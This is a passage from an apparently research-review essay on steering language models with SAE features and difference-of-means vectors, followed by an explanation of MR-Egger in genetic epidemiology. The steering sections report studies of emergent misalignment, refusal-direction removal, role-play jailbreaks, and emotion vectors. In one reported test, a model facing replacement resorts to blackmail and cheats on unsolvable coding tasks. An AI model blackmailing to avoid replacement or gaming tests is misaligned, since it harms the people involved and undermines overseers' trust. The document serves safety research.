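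The gap between SAE features and neurons partly reflects how often each method got the language right, because a translation into the wrong language scores close to zero. A crude correction is to divide each score by the share of outputs in the right language. For Llama, this would put neurons ahead in French (31 against 23) and Spanish (22 against 17). Steering with SAE features was clearly better at getting the model to use the right language, but it is uncertain whether it did less harm to the translation.

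A question-answering test separates the two more neatly. The questions were in English and Llama had to answer in German, Spanish or Chinese.

| Language | Answers in the right language: prompt | Answers in the right language: SAE feature | Of these, correct: prompt | Of these, correct: SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% | 38% | 75% | 71% |
| Spanish | 29% | 80% | 62% | 55% |
| Chinese | 20% | 82% | 65% | 58% |

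Steering was much more reliable than prompting in Spanish and Chinese, and answers in the right language were only 4 to 7 points less likely to be correct. Even that small loss could be chance, because there were 100 questions per language and the prompted Chinese figure rests on only 20 answers. Using the prompt and the feature together put 84% to 96% of answers in the right language. Zwirner and colleagues also found that making the steering 50% stronger did not harm translation, while halving it sharply reduced both language accuracy and quality. Unlike the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, this feature worked well across a range of strengths.

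Ronge and colleagues found that some features in Llama 3.1 8B steered the model as intended and others did not. One coffee feature changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee at a strength of 2, and at −2 it stopped the model from naming coffee as a Brazilian crop. More abstract features also worked. A feature for regret and sadness turned a cheerful opening about summer into a sorrowful one.

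Other features were less dependable. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5, hot tea at 6, and faulty grammar at 8. A tennis feature made the model name soccer as its favourite sport at a strength of 1 and tennis at 2. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". Steering against it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".

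Ronge and colleagues say they hand-picked these cases, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. They also used a single random seed, so the detour through soccer may have been a fluke that would disappear in an average over 50 answers. The "coff" feature is more troubling, because its response to "coffin" was consistent with its effect and only the label was wrong. Labels also don't identify a unique feature. In one layer, Ronge and colleagues found five features with coffee-related labels, and those labels did not predict which coffee words would activate which feature. Someone who wants "the" coffee feature has to steer with each one to see what it does.

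### What a like-for-like comparison needs

To compare the specificity of two steering vectors, one should first adjust their strengths until both produce the intended effect to the same degree. Comparing them at the same nominal strength, or each at its own best strength, can favour the less specific one.

Suppose an SAE feature changes the intended behaviour by 0.1 points per unit of strength and another behaviour by 0.005. A difference-of-means vector changes the same two behaviours by 0.5 and 0.05. In small doses the SAE feature is twice as specific, with a side effect of 5% of the intended effect instead of 10%. But suppose that any vector also disturbs the second behaviour by 0.001 times the square of its strength, because large pushes take the model outside its normal range. To move the intended behaviour by a full point, the SAE feature needs a strength of 10 and the other vector a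 strength of 2. Their side effects are then

SAE feature: 10 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 10² = 0.15

Difference of means: 2 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 2² = 0.104

The cleaner direction now has the larger side effect, because it is weaker and must be applied more strongly. For an intended change of half a point, the side effects would be almost equal (0.050 and 0.051). Which direction is more specific can therefore depend on the size of the intended change.

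None of the studies above makes this comparison between SAE features and difference-of-means vectors. *AxBench* includes both but uses each at its best strength and doesn't measure other behaviours. Anthropic and O'Brien and colleagues measured side effects but didn't test difference-of-means vectors. In February 2026, Goyal and Daumé described specificity as under-examined for steering in general. In October, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) listed replacing its difference-based directions with SAE features as future work.

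A proper test is possible with existing tools. It could compare both kinds of vector on Ong and colleagues' list of 67 behaviours, using the same model and layer and matching the vectors' strengths by their effect on the intended behaviour. The SAE features should be ones that researchers have selected for their effects, since a feature that barely steers would need a very high strength to match. The difference-of-means vectors should come from carefully matched prompts, so that a poor choice of vectors doesn't bias the comparison against either method. Duan has tried to predict the side effects of SAE features, which could help narrow down the candidates.

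## Which features change whole groups of behaviours at once?

Features that represent a kind of character or mood seem to have the broadest effects. Steering with one of them can make a model recommend crimes and express a wish to control everyone's lives, two behaviours with little in common except that the same sort of character would do both. With refusal, by contrast, many different directions change a single behaviour.

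### Persona features

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad output, such as code with security holes, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, after OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind this change. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad code or advice. The prompts covered eight categories, including health, dangerous activities, power-seeking and vulnerable users. They then steered the original model with each of 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and kept the ten that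 produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues found that adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a cartoonish villain, and that subtracting it from the misaligned models removed most of their misalignment. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. It rose when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's misalignment score was still zero at that level.

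Most of the other nine features related to sarcasm or fiction, and they did not all cause the same misbehaviour. On a wider set of prompts, the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. The ten features probably lead to bad behaviour by at least two routes, because their effects differ in kind, and if they all raised one general tendency to misbehave, the effects should differ mainly in size.

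The search favoured broad features because it ranked features by their average effect on 44 varied prompts, so it can't show how common broad features are. Wang and colleagues also measured little besides misbehaviour and incoherence, so the toxic persona feature might also affect arithmetic or translation.

Another worry is that the broad changes in behaviour may come from steering too strongly. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a published feature that is active when a model doesn't recognise a name. Steering hard with it made the model decline to answer questions, but setting it to values it reaches on ordinary prompts barely changed how often the model declined. The evidence for the toxic persona feature's broad effect is stronger, since the feature becomes more active in misaligned models without any steering, and subtracting it in those models reduces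 the misbehaviour. A stricter test would set the feature in the original model to the value it takes in a misaligned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad code would then strengthen a bad character, because this makes bad code more likely. But strengthening that character also makes everything else it would say more likely. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that if fine-tuning amounts to adding the same vector on every run of the model, it is literally steering. On this view, emergent misalignment is the side effect of steering along a direction that nobody chose.

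Later work supports parts of this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists, so the fine-tuning can't have created them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62%, and could also bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Good characters seem to have features too, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports features that reduce misalignment.

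### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a difference-of-means vector for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 and built their vectors from prompts that tell a model to show or suppress the trait. To weaken a trait, one can subtract its vector while the model answers, or use *preventative steering*, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning does less to build it into the weights. Chen and Arditi recommend preventative steering because it preserves general ability, as measured by MMLU.

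*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this steering also leaves refusals unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination, with and without the hallucination vector, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no vector | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest vector | Hallucination score, strongest vector |
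|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector intended to prevent hallucination did far more to protect refusals. Most of the change in refusals came at low strengths, where all three models still scored above 96% for hallucination. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so testing only general ability would have missed the change.

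This side effect is welcome, and part of it may come from undoing damage done by the fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on data for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) complied with only 8% to 48% of the same requests, so the hallucination data itself probably weakened refusals. Perhaps that data pushed the models towards a generally careless character, and the vector captured that character better than it captured hallucination. Tang and colleagues did not report how often the original models complied, so we can't tell whether the vector restored the original level of refusal or pushed refusals above it.

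The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another benchmark, XSTest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be noise.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors while the models generated text. This reduced both traits to below 6%, and at least 89% of the output stayed coherent except in one case, where coherence fell to 40%. But they did this to the original models, which already showed little of either trait, so the results don't show which method does less damage for the same benefit. *PERSONA* (2026) reports personality steering without any loss on MMLU, but its method adjusts the steering strength for each prompt and sets it near zero for MMLU questions. The result is therefore little evidence of what the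 vectors do when they are active.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested whether persona vectors can be set independently, using 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait *natural* if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models normally avoid, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

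The natural traits may be easier to move than they look. Zeng and colleagues steered only towards each trait, and a trait that starts at 95 points can gain only five.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs interfered so badly that both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. This never happened in the 51 pairs that included at least one of the model's three natural traits. The effects of two vectors should add up when the steps are small, so these steps were evidently much too large for that. They used both vectors at full strength, and weaker ones might have worked.

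### Refusal: many directions, one behaviour

Arditi and colleagues first described refusal as a single direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Removing this difference-of-means vector from a chat model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Che and Li later found that a refusal direction also affects refusals at the values it takes on ordinary prompts, so the effect doesn't depend on extreme steering.

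Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. A question may leave out necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or assume the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a separate vector for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles.

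Adding any of the 11 vectors had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues chose 200 test prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, each vector raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The share of correct decisions stayed near 50%, so steering made the model refuse more often but not more accurately.

All vectors look alike when a model refuses nearly everything, so the results Joad and colleagues got with weaker steering are more informative. They found the same trade-off, although some of the vectors unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The wording of the responses did differ between vectors. Vectors built from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it is not human, and those built from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

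By contrast, when the direction for safety refusals was removed, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal prevented more refusals than removing the direction for any single kind. It seems that adding any of these directions is enough to cause refusal, but that no single kind's direction is necessary for all the others.

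Joad and colleagues explain this with SAE features. A small core of features is active in most kinds of refusal, and many others are specific to a topic or style. Each of the 11 vectors combines the core with a different mix of specialised features, so adding any of them triggers the shared behaviour, while the specialised features affect the wording. When the researchers steered with the average direction of the ten features most associated with a given kind of refusal, they found the same trade-off.

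Refusal is therefore more like height, which many genetic variants affect, than like a gene with many effects. But although several vectors change refusal, a single one may also change other things, as the benchmark losses from steering O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature suggest.

### What else moves when safety behaviours change

*SteeringSafety* tests five steering methods on this question, mainly in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Its researchers steered the models to refuse less, to hallucinate less and to show less bias, and each time measured the other behaviours on 18 datasets. They summarise the side effects as

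entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all other datasets)

Squaring gives large changes extra weight and ignores their sign. An entanglement of 10 points could mean that all 16 datasets moved by 10 points, or that one moved by 40 points and the other 15 didn't move.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, changed the most, along with moral and political judgements. Their average entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. The researchers had discarded any setting that changed next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts too much, which probably helped protect reasoning. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

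The side effects differed greatly between models. Suppressing refusal badly damaged moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly affected it in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Even in a single model, two methods aimed at the same kind of hallucination had opposite effects on another kind. We therefore can't predict which other behaviours will change from the intended behaviour alone, and side effects found in one model may not occur in another. Steering for an apparently harmless purpose can also weaken refusals, so refusal is worth testing even when it isn't the target.

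### When breadth helps

A persona feature affects many behaviours at once, which is a drawback for someone who wants to change a single behaviour but is the intended effect for someone who wants to change a whole disposition. A narrow feature would be less useful for changing a disposition, because nobody could list every way a villain might misbehave and find a separate vector for each.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, give the strongest evidence that one direction can change many behaviours at once, using models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. A model's position along the resulting vector, the Assistant Axis, shows how close it is to its usual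 helpful character. Steering the models away from that character made them more willing to take on other identities, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Models can drift along this axis without any steering, especially in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or about the model's own nature. Lu and colleagues prevented this with *activation capping*. If v is the axis (with length one) and τ is a chosen minimum, then

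h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If τ is 10, an activation with a value of 7 along the axis is raised by 3, and one with a value of 12 is unchanged. The rule was applied in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and in 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use role play to elicit them, with no loss on four benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

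A 60% cut is impressive for one direction, but these prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third still work. Lu and colleagues also seem to have chosen the layers and the minimum using the same tests, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new tests. None of the four benchmarks covers fiction or acting, where keeping a model close to its usual character would be most likely to do harm.

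Training can have similarly broad benefits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and it improved on dozens of other benchmarks.

Changing many behaviours at once helps only if they all move in the desired direction, and emotion vectors show how this can fail. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, built a vector for each emotion from the activations, and used the vectors to steer the model in tests of misbehaviour. In one test, an earlier version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without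 steering, 72% with the "desperate" vector and 0% with the "calm" vector, with both vectors applied at only 5% of the typical length of an activation.

The same vectors affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks that had no honest solution. The cheating rate rose from about 5% with the strongest steering against desperation to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it. Over the same range for calm, the rate fell from about 65% to 10%. In one example with the "desperate" vector, the model cheated without sounding desperate, so emotional wording can't always explain why a vector affects several behaviours.

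Measuring only one kind of misbehaviour can hide another. The "angry" vector increased blackmail at lower strengths but reduced it at higher ones, partly because the model told the whole company about the affair and no longer had a secret to use as a threat. If we counted only blackmail, this drop would look like an improvement.

Strengthening the calm vector made the model more sycophantic. Steering against it reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher and increased blackmail and cheating, so no strength of this one vector improves all of these behaviours. A second vector might cancel the extra sycophancy, but Zeng and colleagues found that two vectors that work well separately can fail when combined.

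## How does MR-Egger detect pleiotropy in genetic studies?

MR-Egger detects direct pleiotropy by comparing weak genetic variants with strong ones. If variants affect heart disease only by changing cholesterol, then a variant that barely changes cholesterol should barely change the risk of heart disease. If the weak variants still tend to raise the risk, they probably do so by another route. Similarly, when steering changes two behaviours at once, it may change the second through the first or by another route.

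### Genes as a natural experiment

People with high LDL cholesterol have more coronary artery disease. That doesn't prove LDL causes the disease, because a *confounder*, such as diet, could affect both. *Mendelian randomization* avoids much of this problem by studying genetic variants that alter LDL. A child randomly inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene, so these variants divide people into groups with higher and lower LDL, much as a clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo.

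In *Lifelong Reduction of LDL-Cholesterol Related to a Common Variant*, Linsel-Nitschke, Götz and colleagues (2008) examined a variant in the gene for the LDL receptor. Each copy of the rarer version lowered LDL by 0.19 mmol/L in both children and adults. Across six studies that compared patients with healthy people, each copy lowered the odds of coronary artery disease by 18%.

Here the variant is the *instrument*, LDL is the *exposure*, and coronary artery disease is the *outcome*. To conclude that LDL affects the disease, we need three assumptions. *Relevance* means the instrument is associated with the exposure. *Independence* means the instrument is not associated with any confounder of the exposure and the outcome. The *exclusion restriction* means the instrument affects the outcome only through the exposure.

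Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016) point out in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments* that researchers can fully test only the first of these, because the other two involve every possible confounder, including unmeasured ones. Linsel-Nitschke and colleagues could make partial checks. Their variant was unrelated to age, sex, smoking, diabetes and hypertension. After they accounted for LDL, the variant was no longer associated with the disease (odds ratio 0.99), but the confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.16 leaves room for a moderate direct effect.

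The exclusion restriction permits mediated but not direct pleiotropy. Spurious pleiotropy can also violate it. Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations*, give the example of variants near the gene *APOE* associated with both LDL and Alzheimer's disease. Variants elsewhere in the genome that alter LDL provide no evidence that LDL causes Alzheimer's, and a closer analysis found that different variants near *APOE* account for the two associations.

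### The ratio estimate and the line through the origin

As before, a variant's total effect T on the outcome is its direct effect d plus b times its effect g on the exposure. For variant j,

Tⱼ = dⱼ + bgⱼ

where b is the effect of the exposure on the outcome. If the exclusion restriction holds, dⱼ is zero and a single variant is enough to estimate b:

b = Tⱼ / gⱼ

For the LDL variant, Tⱼ is the natural logarithm of 0.82, or −0.198, and gⱼ is −0.19. The *ratio estimate* is therefore 1.04, so lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L would cut the odds of coronary artery disease by about 65%. A larger analysis from 2012, which *From Phenotype to Genotype and Beyond* summarises, pooled data on 312,321 people and found a 54.5% lower risk per mmol/L. That is about 2.5 times the benefit in five-year statin trials, presumably because people carry their variants for life. The trials support the genetic evidence that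 LDL matters, but a ratio estimate is a poor guide to what a drug will achieve in a few years.

If the variant does have a direct effect, the ratio is b + dⱼ/gⱼ. The error is largest for weak variants because gⱼ is in the denominator.

With many variants, the standard approach is to average the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If sⱼ is the standard error of Tⱼ, the *inverse-variance-weighted* estimate is

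b = Σ(gⱼTⱼ/sⱼ²) / Σ(gⱼ²/sⱼ²)

This is also the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin when we plot each variant's effect on the outcome against its effect on the exposure. Forcing the line through the origin means assuming that a variant with no effect on the exposure has no effect on the outcome.

Suppose we have five variants with equal standard errors. Each has a direct effect of 0.05, and the true value of b is 0.4.

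| Variant | Effect on exposure (g) | Effect on outcome (T) | Ratio (T/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The sum of gⱼTⱼ is 0.295 and the sum of gⱼ² is 0.55, so the line through the origin has a slope of 0.295/0.55 = 0.536, which overstates the effect of the exposure by about a third. Collecting more data on the same variants wouldn't reduce this error, since the example contains no noise.

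### Letting the line miss the origin

MR-Egger fits the same weighted regression but doesn't force the line through the origin:

Tⱼ = a + bgⱼ + error

Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015) introduced MR-Egger in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*. They adapted Egger's test, which checks whether small medical studies report systematically larger effects than big ones. When they do, it is often because small studies that found nothing went unpublished. In MR-Egger, a weak variant corresponds to a small study.

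In the example, the average exposure effect is 0.3 and the average outcome effect is 0.17. Each increase of 0.1 in g raises T by 0.04, so the slope is 0.4. The intercept is 0.17 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.05. MR-Egger recovers both the true effect of the exposure and the average direct effect, even though all five variants violate the exclusion restriction.

The direct effects don't have to be equal. If they were 0.07, 0.03, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.07, the points would scatter around the line, but the slope and intercept would be the same. What matters is that the direct effects are unrelated to the exposure effects. This assumption is called *InSIDE*, for "instrument strength independent of direct effect", and it replaces the exclusion restriction. With equal standard errors and no noise, the fitted slope is

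b + cov(d, g)/var(g)

where cov(d, g) is the covariance between the direct effects and the exposure effects, and var(g) is the variance of the exposure effects. The slope is correct if the covariance is zero.

People with more HDL cholesterol have less heart disease. In a 2016 analysis by Bowden and colleagues, the standard method, which fits a line through the origin, suggested that raising HDL by one standard deviation cuts the odds of coronary artery disease by 22%. MR-Egger put the reduction at about 1% and found a statistically significant negative intercept, which suggests that variants that raise HDL tend to protect the heart through something other than HDL. Trials of treatments that raise HDL also point to little or no benefit. For LDL, both methods found a strong harmful effect.

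### What the intercept can miss

Variants can have direct effects even when the intercept is zero. In the example, direct effects of 0.02, −0.02, 0, −0.02 and 0.02 would give an intercept of zero because they average zero, although four of the five variants are pleiotropic. Geneticists call this *balanced* pleiotropy. It does little harm if InSIDE holds, since both lines still have a slope of 0.4. Disagreement between the variants' ratios can reveal it.

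Direct effects that grow with instrument strength are a more serious problem. Suppose each variant's direct effect is 0.2 times its exposure effect and b is still 0.4. Each variant's outcome effect is then exactly 0.6 times its exposure effect. MR-Egger gives an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.6, the same slope as a line fitted through the origin. Because the ratio is the same for every variant, the data give no sign that this estimate is wrong.

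This can easily happen when variants act through a confounder. Suppose some variants raise body weight, which raises both LDL and blood pressure. A variant with twice the effect on weight will have about twice the effect on LDL and twice the effect on heart disease through blood pressure. Burgess and Thompson (2017), in *Interpreting findings from Mendelian randomization using the MR-Egger method*, find it hard to imagine how InSIDE could hold if several variants act through confounders. InSIDE is more plausible if the variants' direct effects run through unrelated pathways. InSIDE was doubtful even in the HDL analysis, because many of those variants also alter LDL and triglycerides in roughly fixed proportions. MR-Egger's agreement with the trials may therefore be partly luck.

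When InSIDE fails, MR-Egger's accuracy depends on the variants. In one 2015 simulation by Bowden and colleagues, with a true effect of zero, MR-Egger's average estimate was 0.02 and the standard method's was 0.12. In a 2016 simulation by Bowden and colleagues, about 30% of the variants acted through a confounder, and MR-Egger did worse than the standard method, with an estimate of 0.70 compared with 0.43. A likely reason is that the invalid variants were also the strongest, so they pulled up the far end of the fitted line.

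There is no simple way to test InSIDE. To calculate a variant's direct effect, we need to know b, which is what we are trying to estimate. Using the fitted slope instead doesn't help, because regression makes the leftover errors uncorrelated with the exposure effects whether or not InSIDE holds.

Burgess and Thompson interpret a non-zero intercept as a sign that the average direct effect isn't zero, that InSIDE fails, or both. Any of these is a reason to doubt the standard estimate, but the intercept measures the average direct effect only if InSIDE holds. InSIDE probably fails if the intercept is larger than any single variant's effect on the outcome.

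### Low power and noisy measurements

The intercept test often misses pleiotropy. In 2015 Bowden and colleagues simulated 25 variants whose direct effects were all positive. The test detected them in 9% to 25% of runs, depending on the sample size, compared with the 5% expected without pleiotropy. In another simulation, adding variants raised the detection rate from 6% with three variants to 67% with 50 and 94% with 150.

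The MR-Egger slope is also imprecise. The precision of the slope of a line through the origin depends on the sum of the squared exposure effects, which is 0.55 in the five-variant example. The precision of the MR-Egger slope depends on the sum of the effects' squared distances from their average, which is only 0.10. For the same amount of noise, the MR-Egger standard error is therefore √5.5, or about 2.3, times as large. If every variant had the same exposure effect, MR-Egger could not fit a line.

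A null result from MR-Egger is therefore weak evidence against an effect. When Bowden and colleagues applied it to 29 variants for blood pressure, the estimated effect of systolic pressure on coronary artery disease shrank to about a quarter of the standard estimate and was no longer significant. Trials of drugs that lower blood pressure show that it is harmful, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include the trial results, so they didn't conclude that blood pressure is harmless.

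Noise in the exposure effects causes a further problem, called *dilution*. It spreads the points out horizontally, which flattens the line. Bowden, Del Greco and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses*, show that the slope shrinks by a factor of about

I² = (variance of the true exposure effects) / (variance of the measured exposure effects)

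Suppose the five variants had no direct effects and I² was 0.75. The slope would fall from 0.4 to about 0.3. Since the line still has to pass through the average point, where g is 0.3 and T is 0.12, the intercept would rise from zero to 0.03, so dilution can look like pleiotropy. In simulations with balanced pleiotropy, the intercept test gave a false positive in 10% of runs when I² was 0.75, and in 33% when the variants were weaker and I² was 0.4. Bowden, Del Greco and colleagues advise caution when I² is below 0.9. One remedy is to add extra noise, measure how quickly the slope shrinks, and extrapolate back to no noise. This worked well in the simulations when the variants were strong and less well when they were weak.

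Measuring the exposure and the outcome in the same people adds another bias, because the same chance fluctuations affect both gⱼ and Tⱼ. Bowden (2017), in *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression*, recommends against using the method in its current form on such data.

### Outliers and arbitrary signs

One unusual variant can greatly change the result. If we add a sixth variant to the table, with an exposure effect of 1 and no effect on the outcome, the MR-Egger slope goes from 0.4 to −0.12. The slope through the origin falls from 0.54 to 0.19 but stays positive. Burgess and Thompson warn that this is a particular risk for body mass index, because variants near one gene, *FTO*, affect it much more than any others do. They suggest repeating the analysis with each variant left out in turn.

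The choice of variants can also affect whether the intercept test is significant. Bowden, Del Greco and colleagues used 57 variants to study LDL and coronary artery disease and found an intercept of −0.010 (p = 0.03). The other 2016 analysis used data from the same two research consortia but selected variants by different rules. Its intercepts for LDL were −0.009 and −0.006, neither significant. All of these analyses found that LDL raises the risk of coronary artery disease, so the disagreement was only about pleiotropy.

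Another weakness of MR-Egger is that its result depends on which version of each variant we count. Suppose a variant comes in two versions, C and T. If each extra copy of C raises LDL by 0.2, then each extra copy of T lowers it by 0.2, and the choice of which to count is arbitrary. Switching reverses the signs of both gⱼ and Tⱼ. The line through the origin stays the same, because gⱼTⱼ and gⱼ² don't change, but the MR-Egger line does change. If we reverse the signs for variants 2 and 4 in the table, the slope becomes 0.535 and the intercept 0.002. The intercept then shows almost no sign of the pleiotropy, and the slope is nearly as wrong as the standard one.

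Researchers usually count whichever version raises the exposure, so that every gⱼ is positive. This convention gives everyone the same answer from the same data, and Burgess and Thompson think it may make pleiotropy easier to detect. Lin, Pan and Pan (2022) object in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization* that InSIDE might hold for some other, unknown choice of signs. If so, the convention generally violates InSIDE, and the resulting bias doesn't go away with more data.

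They tested 48 pairs of risk factors and diseases with MR-Egger and found 7 significant effects under the usual convention of making every gⱼ positive, and 17 with the signs in the original datasets. For fasting glucose and stroke, the estimate was −0.44 with the convention and 0.17 without it, and both were significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests. The drop from 17 to 7 doesn't show that the other ten effects were false, because the convention also brings the exposure effects closer together, which lowers the method's power and worsens dilution. But since an arbitrary choice of signs can change the direction of the estimate, preferring one choice needs a better justification than convenience.

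### Methods with different assumptions

The *weighted median* is the middle of the variants' ratio estimates, with more precise estimates given more weight. With enough data, it gives the right answer if at least half of the weight comes from valid variants, however biased the other estimates are. In the table, where every variant is invalid, it gives about 0.52 instead of 0.4.

If only the two weakest variants have direct effects of 0.05, most of the weight comes from the three valid variants, and the weighted median is exactly 0.4. MR-Egger gives 0.25 because the direct effects are concentrated among the weak variants, which violates the InSIDE assumption. Even the line through the origin is more accurate, with a slope of 0.43. Neither the weighted median nor MR-Egger is better in general, because they fail in different circumstances.

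*Causality of anthropometric markers associated with polycystic ovarian syndrome* describes the three steps MR-PRESSO uses to look for outliers. The method tests whether the variants as a whole show signs of pleiotropy, removes any outliers, and checks whether removing them changed the estimate. Burgess and colleagues point out that several variants with similar errors can hide one another because none stands out alone.

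*Multivariable Mendelian randomization* handles pathways that researchers already suspect. It includes several exposures in one regression,

Tⱼ = b₁g₁ⱼ + b₂g₂ⱼ + … + error

where g₁ⱼ might be variant j's effect on HDL and g₂ⱼ its effect on LDL. An effect on heart disease through LDL then no longer counts towards HDL. The method can't correct for a pathway that nobody has measured, and it can't separate two exposures if every variant changes them in the same proportion.

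Burgess and colleagues recommend the inverse-variance-weighted method for the main analysis, followed by several methods that make different assumptions. The combination they suggest is the weighted median, MR-RAPS and MR-cML, without MR-Egger. MR-RAPS reduces the influence of outliers and otherwise relies on InSIDE, while MR-cML tries to identify the invalid variants and assumes that the valid ones form the largest group whose ratios agree. Burgess and Thompson still consider MR-Egger a worthwhile secondary check but think that researchers adopted it too quickly. They would be reluctant to rely on an effect that only MR-Egger detects if the standard method detects none.

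Journals have become stricter as easy-to-use software and public data have led to many weak studies. In a *PLOS Genetics* editorial, *Expectations for papers performing Mendelian randomization analyses*, Williams, Tang and colleagues (2025) say that comparing pleiotropy-robust methods with complementary assumptions "is a must". They also ask for supporting evidence from outside Mendelian randomization, ideally from experiments.

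Agreement between statistical methods can't replace such evidence. When every variant's effect on the outcome is exactly 0.6 times its effect on the exposure, the weighted median, MR-PRESSO and MR-Egger all give 0.6, even though the true value of b is 0.4. Multivariable Mendelian randomization could correct the error, but only if someone had measured the confounder and found variants that affect it and the exposure in different proportions.

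## Can an MR-Egger-style test separate direct from mediated side effects of steering?

An MR-Egger-style test could separate direct from mediated side effects of steering, but only on average over many vectors and under an assumption that steering probably violates. For a single vector, it is better to steer the model while holding the intermediate state at its unsteered value, though this also has problems.

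Nobody appears to have published an MR-Egger test on a language model's features, so the test is proposed here by analogy. *Large-scale machine learning-based phenotyping significantly improves genomic discovery* (2020) is a fairly close precedent. It used MR-Egger to test whether eye pressure affects the shape of the optic nerve head, as scored by a machine learning model, but its 183 instruments were genetic variants. It also ran the test in reverse and found no sign that the shape affects the pressure. A reverse test would also suit steering when it isn't clear which of two behaviours influences the other.

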